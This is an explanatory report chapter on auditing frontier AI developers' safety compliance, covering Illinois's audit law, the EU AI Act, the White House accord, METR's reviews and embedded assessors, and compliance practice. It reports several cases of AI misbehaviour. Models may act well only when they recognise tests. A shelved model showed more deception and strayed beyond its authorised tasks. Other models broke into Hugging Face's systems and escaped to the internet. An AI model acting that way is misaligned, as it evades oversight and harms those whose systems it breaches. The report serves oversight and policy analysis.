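### From criteria to opinion

Suppose that in early 2029 an auditor examines whether a large frontier developer followed its safety framework during 2028. The framework requires the safety team to check every change to a model and record the check before the change reaches users. The rule covers changes to tools, filters and system prompts as well as new weights, and the company made 4,000 such changes that year.

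The auditor starts by setting the criteria for judging the evidence. Here the criterion is that every change has a recorded check dated before the change reached users. If the framework's wording allows two readings, the auditor should choose one before opening any files, because afterwards the company will know which reading it passes and may argue for that one.

The scope sets which models, offices and dates the audit covers. Frameworks under the state laws must cover the risks of internal use. The company might still suggest saving time by leaving out models that only its own engineers use. The auditor should resist this, and should state any exclusion in the report.

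The auditor asks for direct access to the servers that log changes and to the safety team's files. Interviews with engineers are more useful if their managers are not in the room. If the company refuses any of this, the auditor records the refusal and limits the audit opinion accordingly.

An auditor won't read 4,000 files closely, so they draw a sample and test it. Asking an engineer whether the checks took place is the weakest test. Watching the engineer perform a check shows that they can do it under observation. A dated record of a past check is better evidence, and the strongest test is to repeat the check on the archived version and compare the results.

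Suppose the auditor samples 149 changes and finds two with no record of a check. The company replies that one record was in another team's folder, and its time stamp confirms that it predates the release. The other change gave the model a new search tool, so the auditor pulls all 70 changes that added a tool and finds five more without a check. The auditor's written finding states the rule, what the auditor observed, the cause (the form for adding a tool never reached the safety team) and the possible consequences.

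Financial auditors report their conclusions in standard forms. An unqualified opinion means the company met the criteria in all material respects, and a qualified opinion means it did so with a stated exception. An adverse opinion means it did not meet them. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge, they disclaim an opinion. The developer here would probably receive a qualified opinion, with an exception for changes that added tools.

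The wording also shows how much work the auditor did. "In our opinion, the company complied" expresses reasonable assurance, while "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that it did not comply" expresses limited assurance, which takes much less testing.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose 2% of the 4,000 changes have no check. Each randomly chosen change then has a 98% chance of having one, and the probability that all 60 changes in a sample have one is about 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%. The auditor therefore has about a 70% chance of finding at least one change without a check. For a 95% chance, the sample size n must satisfy 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the auditor needs to sample at least 149 changes.

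| Share of records that are defective | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a very large set of records. If the set has only 4,000, the auditor needs slightly fewer records than shown in most rows and about 2,100 in the last.

Even if all 60 sampled records are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the defect rate is below about 5%, so nearly 200 of the 4,000 changes could still have gone unchecked.

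Random sampling can estimate how common a fault is, but it is a poor way to find a rare, serious one. If a single change switched off the biosecurity filter, a sample of 149 would have less than a 4% chance of including it. A sensible auditor would examine every change to a safety filter and every new model, then sample the rest at random. Only the random sample supports an estimate for the changes nobody examined.

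### What Illinois will require from 2028

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the Illinois audit requirement adds independent verification to laws that otherwise rely on documents developers write themselves. The Act as signed requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

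The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The Act doesn't require the state to approve the auditor. It bans financial interests between the auditor and the company it audits, but doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as one.

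The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read files on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. These rules are understandable when the files describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but an auditor without notes may be unable to defend an opinion a year later. One solution would be to store the auditor's working papers at the company and give the auditor a digital fingerprint of them.

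The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, assess its internal controls, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information reviewed, name the audit staff, and disclose their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

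The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". In the example, one auditor might call six unchecked tools a material deviation, and another might mention them only in passing.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask for access to the report, the Act again grants it "with redactions". This is a surprising weakness, since the developer makes the redactions. But the Act also exempts any unredacted version the officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected them to obtain full copies sometimes, perhaps through court proceedings. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

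A developer that does not get the audit done faces the same maximum penalties as one that violates its framework. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day. The first audits may therefore have only a few months of records to test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement starts.

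Under the Act, the audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would examine compliance with them only indirectly, for example because the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents. The law firm's summary describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

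An audit under the Act doesn't certify that a model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework lets the chief executive approve any model, whatever its test scores, after reading a two-page memo. If the chief executive reads the memo every time, the auditor may have to report substantial compliance. The auditor can criticise this arrangement when assessing internal controls, but the Act doesn't let the auditor substitute a better threshold or block a release.

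### When European providers assess themselves

The EU comes closer to certifying the product, because a conformity assessment checks whether the high-risk system itself meets the AI Act's requirements. In many cases, though, the provider carries out the assessment.

The Act calls this route "internal control". The maker of the applicant-ranking software checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the software meets the requirements, and that the development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. This route doesn't require an outside assessor, so it is not an independent audit.

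| System | Who assesses it under Article 43 |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems on the list, such as remote identification | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body |

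A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and may ask for more evidence or test the AI system itself. It can also access the training data if necessary. Its certificates last at most four years for listed uses and five for products. During that time, it periodically audits the provider to check that the quality management system still works.

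The difference from Illinois matters when a company faithfully follows a bad rule. A notified body could refuse a certificate for a face-recognition system that performs badly on people with darker skin, even if the provider had met every limit in its own test plan. But it would need a defensible view of what counts as bad performance, and most of the European standards that might help are still drafts. The Act requires no equivalent assessment of general-purpose models before release, and relies instead on the AI Office's powers to investigate.

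### Rules for the auditors themselves

An unqualified auditor can make a weak company look good, so some standards and bills regulate auditors instead of developers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to the general rules for certification bodies. Those general rules prohibit a certification body from advising a company on setting up the management system it certifies. A national accreditation body can check that the certification body follows the rules, which gives customers some reason to trust the certificate.

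An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers and their models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their models. This would have given them a strong incentive to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

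Assembly Bill 1405, a more modest proposal, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register before carrying out certain audits and given people a way to report misconduct to the state. Neither proposal would have required developers to commission an audit. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no register of auditors.

A federal law could displace the Illinois duty before it begins. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

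### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were working, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

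The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The news site Semafor, which broke the story, called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House then published the deadlines in a statement. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

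The commitment on boards is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The listed commitments don't specify what qualifies someone as an auditor, which files auditors may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. Stan notes that they also set no deadline for finishing the audits. Because the companies write their own minimum standards, two of them could pass audits against quite different rules.

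The deadlines are also in an awkward order, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. A board committee that meets on 31 January might have only the standards to review. Hiring early could still help if the auditor comments on the draft standards, although an auditor who helps write the criteria is less independent when judging against them.

Under the statement, the auditor also helps to "monitor model safety". Monitoring is normally a control that the company operates and the auditor checks. An outside firm that did both would be checking its own work.

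### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published some of the most detailed outside reviews of a developer's safety claims. Its October 2026 review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The argument consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

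Unlike the audit of 4,000 changes, METR's review had no population of records to sample. The reviewers had to judge whether the evidence supported a conclusion about risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

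The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR could not establish that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The Risk Report lists reasons for doubt, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce reassuring results. METR saw the report but not the underlying systems, so it could not check for itself how well the monitoring worked.

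The internal version of Anthropic's report contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who read only the published report would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

Anthropic never used its veto, but having one limits what a reader can infer from a favourable review, because the published reviews may not be typical if a company can suppress those it dislikes. The same Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may help catch errors, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

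In November METR published a second review under better terms, covering the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. The company could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing passages. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. Anthropic says it has updated its policy's threshold for automated research since the previous Risk Report, so readers have to check which version of the threshold a verdict refers to.

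Reports can change during a review as well. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The versions were dated three weeks apart, and METR published a dated review of each. It also committed to updating its opinion if the public version differed in ways that mattered.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

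An embedded assessor works inside a company for months and can notice things nobody thought to put in a report, while a visiting auditor sees what the company has prepared. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

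| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Veto over publication | None for METR's risk analysis | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | No general right announced | The company can request one |

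OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, which are likely to notice different faults. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation a broader view, which matters if a problem lies between two teams' responsibilities. An assessor limited to an agreed scope might see signs of trouble in a neighbouring system but have no right to investigate.

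Delaying an assessor's findings can do as much harm as redacting them. If an assessor finds a serious flaw a week before a launch and publishes two months after it, customers will have used the model for two months before they can read about the flaw. Some delays are justified, such as those that allow time to fix a security hole, so a fixed maximum delay would be more reassuring than case-by-case requests.

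Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published the detailed terms, but the objection still applies under those terms. A bank can't remove its examiners, and the regulator can punish the bank. METR's main power is to publish its findings or say publicly that the company has stopped cooperating, which has more effect on a company whose reputation rests on safety than on one that doesn't mind the criticism.

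Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the rules for accountants applied. Independent assessors are hard to find because most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have worked or socialised with the people who build them. Disclosure is a start, and a company could reduce the problem further by pairing these specialists with professional auditors who have no ties to the field.

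### Unsettled methods, scarce auditors and paying clients

Some researchers think talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that researchers can debate it and develop standards, instead of relying on private judgement.

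This is a strong objection to any auditor who offers an opinion that a model is safe. In METR's review of Anthropic, careful reviewers ended with a best guess and little confidence in the methods behind it. The objection applies much less to audits of compliance. Checking whether the safety team reviewed each of 4,000 changes requires patience and good access to files, but no theory of how AI systems might escape control. Readers may mistake an opinion on compliance for an opinion on safety, which the Illinois report could prevent by stating prominently that it covers only compliance.

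There are also few people to do the work. Shortly after Illinois lawmakers passed their bill, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the field had roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law will require. The White House accord has shortened that time for six companies, which have until the end of December 2026. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, and Gyges considers it too thinly staffed for even one of the two companies.

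The GPAI Code allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators. A signatory must normally have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, but the Code makes an exception if the signatory has searched early and found nobody suitable. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Trial audits would help to train auditors before 2028, and the Illinois rule that lets a firm contract with specialists should widen the pool of auditors. Accreditation or a public register would be most useful if demand still exceeds supply, because companies will then be tempted to hire whoever is available.

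An auditor who is paid by the developer and hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it. The Illinois limits on fees don't remove this incentive, because the developer can choose a different auditor the following year. A regulator could assign auditors instead, and a field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this approach. Their fees could come from a common fund. Illinois already charges large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering the Act, so it would not need a new way to collect the money.

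A developer could also fund audits through a trust. *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter to AI companies from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot withhold money already committed because it dislikes a ruling. A developer could commit several years of audit fees in the same way and give up the right to dismiss the auditor during that time. It would still decide whether to refill the trust, as Meta does, so the auditor's independence would weaken as the money ran down.

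## How companies comply in practice

An auditor in 2029 can examine only the records a company kept in 2028, so companies have to start keeping them early. A sensible first step is an inventory of every AI model and system they build, sell or use. Each entry needs the version, the purpose, where it is used, and the supplier of any model inside it, because these facts determine which laws apply. The frontier developer in the earlier examples would list its model, the recruitment tool built on it, and any old versions that customers still run.

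### Mapping several laws to one control

The company then compares the laws that cover each entry. Many of these laws require nearly the same work, so a separate process for each would waste time and probably produce conflicting records. A control map avoids this by listing each control once, next to its owner and every rule it helps satisfy. Part of the developer's map for 2028 might look like this.

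| Control and owner | GPAI Code | State laws | Single rule the company adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework (head of safety) | At least every 12 months | At least once a year | Every January, and after any serious incident |
| Release a changed framework (legal department) | To the AI Office within five business days of approval | Published with reasons within 30 days | Both on the day the change takes effect |
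| Keep evaluation records (biosecurity lead) | 10 years after the model's release | Five years for the unredacted text of published documents | Whichever period ends later |
| Draft the first incident report (head of security) | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | Within 48 hours of the alert |

Adopting the strictest rule works well for deadlines and storage periods, but less well when laws define an event differently. For example, a signatory of the GPAI Code should report stolen model weights, but the state laws don't require a report until somebody is hurt. So the map needs a note wherever a shared control doesn't settle what each law requires.

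The company finds missing evidence by asking the person responsible for each commitment for the latest record. If the head of security has a triage procedure but no record of its use in a real or practice alert, the company should run a drill. Engineers can then build checks into the tools that staff already use, such as a release gate that blocks a model without an approved test result.

A developer can build on existing industry practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares these practices with the Code's safety and security measures.

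### One framework for California and the EU

The nonprofit evaluator METR has published a sample framework that anyone may copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the GPAI Code and secondarily on California's SB 53 and the common elements of existing safety policies. A key shows whether each passage derives from EU rules, California's law or neither. If a company later wants to delete a sentence, its lawyers can see which duty it was meant to fulfil.

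The section on Model Reports combines the two regimes' requirements so that one report can serve both. It follows the Code's list of contents, then adds the release date, supported languages, types of output and restrictions on use, citing SB 53 in a footnote. A shared document still needs revising when a new law passes. The August version, written before California enacted SB 53, had no section on reporting risks from internal use, and the November 2025 version added one.

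Some of the sample's commitments are specific enough to audit. The imaginary developer promises lighter tests at set points, including at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) and before the model receives new tools. But the next line is a placeholder that reads "Add justification for chosen trigger points." A company that gave little justification would have all the right headings but little evidence that its choices were sound. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either regime and doesn't believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

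OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, both to meet California's framework requirement and to publicly summarize its EU framework. It uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and treats the EU Model Report and California's transparency report as one document. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly separates legal compliance from its own policy. It addresses the new laws through public documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

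Separate documents make it easier to see which promises a company offers as legal compliance. They also let the company put its more ambitious promises where they may be harder to enforce, although a document's title may not determine whether the promises in it are enforceable.

OpenAI's compliance document makes weaker commitments than METR's sample. METR's fictional developer "will seek" independent outside assessment of each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, and "may from time to time" run lighter tests. An auditor could find a breach of METR's wording but could hardly find one of OpenAI's. The full framework that the AI Office receives may be firmer, and the Code's duty to use independent evaluators applies however the summary is worded. In California, though, the published wording binds the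 company.

The document also contains no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI therefore had no tier to assign for that risk in the system cards that the Midas Project criticised, but it had defined tiers for the other three risks.

### How a startup turned 14 requirements into engineering tasks

Frameworks like these come from companies with large legal departments. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a startup with about ten people in development and related roles. The company makes software that helps industrial workers train for and carry out tasks. None of its products counted as high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so he was studying a process he ran.

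Before involving the developers, Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the Act's articles on high-risk systems, transparency and monitoring after release. He sorted them into six groups, including data governance and human oversight, and adapted them to the company in two meetings with its chief technology officer. He set aside duties that mainly concerned leadership or outside assessors.

The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most time the leadership thought it could spare. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner attended. After a presentation on the Act, they split into three groups, each with two of the six topics. For every requirement, they wrote down what the company already did, what the product or the developers needed, and what they could do next. They then came back together and placed each idea on a chart of impact against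 effort.

Afterwards the researchers refined the ideas and agreed on a 12-month plan with the technology chief. The tasks went into the same ticketing system as the company's other software work. The table shows six of the 14 tasks.

| Requirement | First task | How the developers saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Install Langfuse, an open-source tool that records how an AI system behaves | Useful for finding bugs |
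| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Check where the product already does this | Already done |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Document the existing design with screenshots and diagrams | Already done |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Draw diagrams of the software's architecture | Burdensome paperwork |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Update the existing system | Too rigid, and remote from daily work |
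| Data governance (Article 10) | Draw a diagram of how data flows | Unclear what the duty required |

Ten of the 14 requirements matched an existing team goal, an existing practice, or both. Logging was the clearest match. Customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, and one engineer said that with the new tool "we can trace exactly what happened". The check on AI disclosure showed that the product's names, icons and introductory messages already met the requirement, so the team only had to document them.

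Technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance seemed disconnected from the developers' work. All three fell in the low-impact, high-effort part of the chart, which the researchers labelled "Money Pit". The developers called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". The remaining requirement, monitoring after release, depended on a template the European Commission had not yet issued.

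This is a problem for anyone who relies on audits, because outsiders depend heavily on technical documentation and risk records. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest presenting documentation as a way for developers to understand and improve their own system. They don't conclude that lawmakers should drop these duties. The logging example also suggests collecting audit evidence with tools that developers want anyway. Someone would still have to check that the log keeps the right events for long enough, since an engineer fixing a bug may need only last week's events.

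The workshop seems to have changed some attitudes. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. The workshop took 12 hours of staff time, not counting preparation, the governance officer's salary or a year of follow-up work. The workshop gives no basis for estimating a typical company's compliance costs.

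The study covers only one startup, which had willing leaders and existing certificates. Its staff were answering questions from a colleague, though the researchers reduced that problem by bringing in an outside co-facilitator. There was no comparison group, and the researchers tracked the work for only eight weeks. They don't claim that the company achieved compliance, and no auditor tested the resulting records. The study is good evidence that developers can turn legal text into tasks, but weak evidence that they will finish the ones they dislike.

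### Certificates that developers may not know about

The startup already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system, yet one of the tasks from the workshop was to "communicate ISO 42001 risk management to team". The certified process evidently hadn't become part of the developers' daily work.

Large developers also cite ISO 42001, sometimes without claiming to be certified. In its governance framework, OpenAI names it among the standards that inform its approach to safety, but lists certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard. A customer who sees an ISO number in a framework should ask for the certificate and its statement of scope, because the certification may not cover the team that tests new models.

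### Building on another company's model

The startup was confused about data governance because it builds on models that other companies train, so it had no training data of its own to govern. It eventually planned to organise its test data, check the quality of the model's inputs and trace its outputs.

A company that builds on someone else's model can produce a lot of evidence itself. For example, the vendor of a recruitment tool can test the whole tool on past job applications, log each ranking, and record when a recruiter overrules it. But the vendor can't find out on its own what data the supplier used to train the model, how the supplier tested it, or whether it has changed.

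Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies building on it the documentation they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties. But the full Model Report goes to the AI Office, so those companies may never see the detailed evidence behind the provider's safety claims.

If the supplier updates its model overnight and the share of qualified applicants in the top half of the list falls from 93% to 88%, the vendor's technical file will still show 93%. To prevent this, the vendor could ask for a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of changes and allows time to test the replacement. A ten-person firm may lack the bargaining power to get those terms from a large supplier, in which case it can rerun its own test every day and suspend the tool if the result drops below the limit.

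Small firms also depend on regulators for guidance. The Act provides for a simplified form they can use for technical documentation, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that it was still unavailable eighteen months after enactment. The startup had to choose between writing a full file that might be unnecessary and waiting for a form with no firm release date.

### OpenAI's release reviews and safety cases

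Frontier developers have more control over their evidence, and OpenAI has changed how it uses its own. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November the company described three stages in a model's life, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

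During research, the model stays in an isolated environment because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment training alone to prevent harm. Next, employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Public release requires wider tests and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use.

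An auditor could check this sequence by asking for the dated record of the review that preceded each move. According to 日本時事新聞, the internal Safety Advisory Group "may" examine these decisions, so the auditor would also need to know when it does and who decides in the cases it does not examine.

A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this published figure doesn't include the time it takes someone to give the order. In the September escape, reviewers had the alert within about 20 minutes, but the job stopped only two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since made the halt automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

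On 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about the risk, backed by evidence. A control map shows that each test took place, whereas in a safety case the developer has to explain why the results justify going ahead. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For now they remain a goal, and a framework is still in preparation.

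Two OpenAI decisions in September show how internal standards can affect a release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

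Shelving a nearly finished model costs money, so this is unusually good evidence that a release standard can change a decision. It is weaker evidence about the standard itself. The reports don't specify the limit the model missed, when OpenAI set it, or whether management could have waived it, and they don't connect the decision to any law. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An auditor would want both models' results on the same tests, and proof that the limits hadn't changed between the two decisions.

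### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by withdrawing it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment.

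Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For instance, stopping theft by the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

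Competition was also a factor. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The third reason is the strongest, since a company shouldn't promise a safeguard it can't build, but the original policy called for a pause in that situation. Ambiguous tests don't explain the change very well either, because Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its complaint was that uncertain results were weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act.

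Anthropic replaced the pledge with measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It also began to publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, Risk Reports. The roadmap's targets, "rather than being hard commitments", are goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. An auditor can easily check whether a Risk Report came out on time, but Anthropic would keep its promise to publish even if the report concluded that the danger had grown.

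Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic defends the change by saying that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, and that openly rewriting the policy was more honest. That is a fair point about candour, but it doesn't address the objection of people who had relied on the pledge.

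Legal exposure may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did. California's law had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier, and a company has an obvious reason to withdraw a promise that a state might enforce. But Anthropic didn't mention legal risk in its explanation, and the executive didn't mention it in the remark. By then Anthropic also had a separate compliance framework, which may have made the voluntary policy less of a legal concern. Drafts, legal advice or board minutes could settle the question.

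Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy up to 26 May, so an auditor reviewing the first half of 2026 would have to check the company's conduct against five versions.

### Lobbying over the rules

Companies also try to change the laws they will have to follow. OpenAI says that it wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and that it will support state legislation until Congress acts. It backs four California bills. SB 813 concerns infrastructure for independent safety assessments, AB 1405 concerns standards for AI auditors, and the other two concern young people and biological threats.

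Supporting better auditors could make OpenAI's own records more credible. It also puts fairly little burden on OpenAI, because AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors and the early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal defence. A bill on independent assessment can therefore serve both the public and the company, depending on details such as who chooses the assessor.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. One set of definitions would spare a developer much of the mapping described above and let regulators compare reports more easily. But harmonisation could mean adopting either the strictest existing rule or the weakest. For example, a national law that replaced the Illinois audit with a self-written report would reduce paperwork, but regulators would lose the evidence the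 audit provides.

Anthropic has also lobbied. It says it has championed transparency legislation and that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform the new laws. Developers' advice is useful because they know which procedures are workable. But they also gain when a law requires what they already do, since their rivals then have to make most of the changes. Readers can better judge a company's position by whether it supports requirements that would constrain its own next release.

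OpenAI's latest proposal might eventually pass that test. On 30 November, the company called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers having to show that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

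## Whether audited compliance makes systems safer

A company can keep perfect records and pass every audit without reducing the danger it documents. Critics of compliance regimes think this happens often, and two scholars have explained how it could happen.

### Two theories of empty compliance

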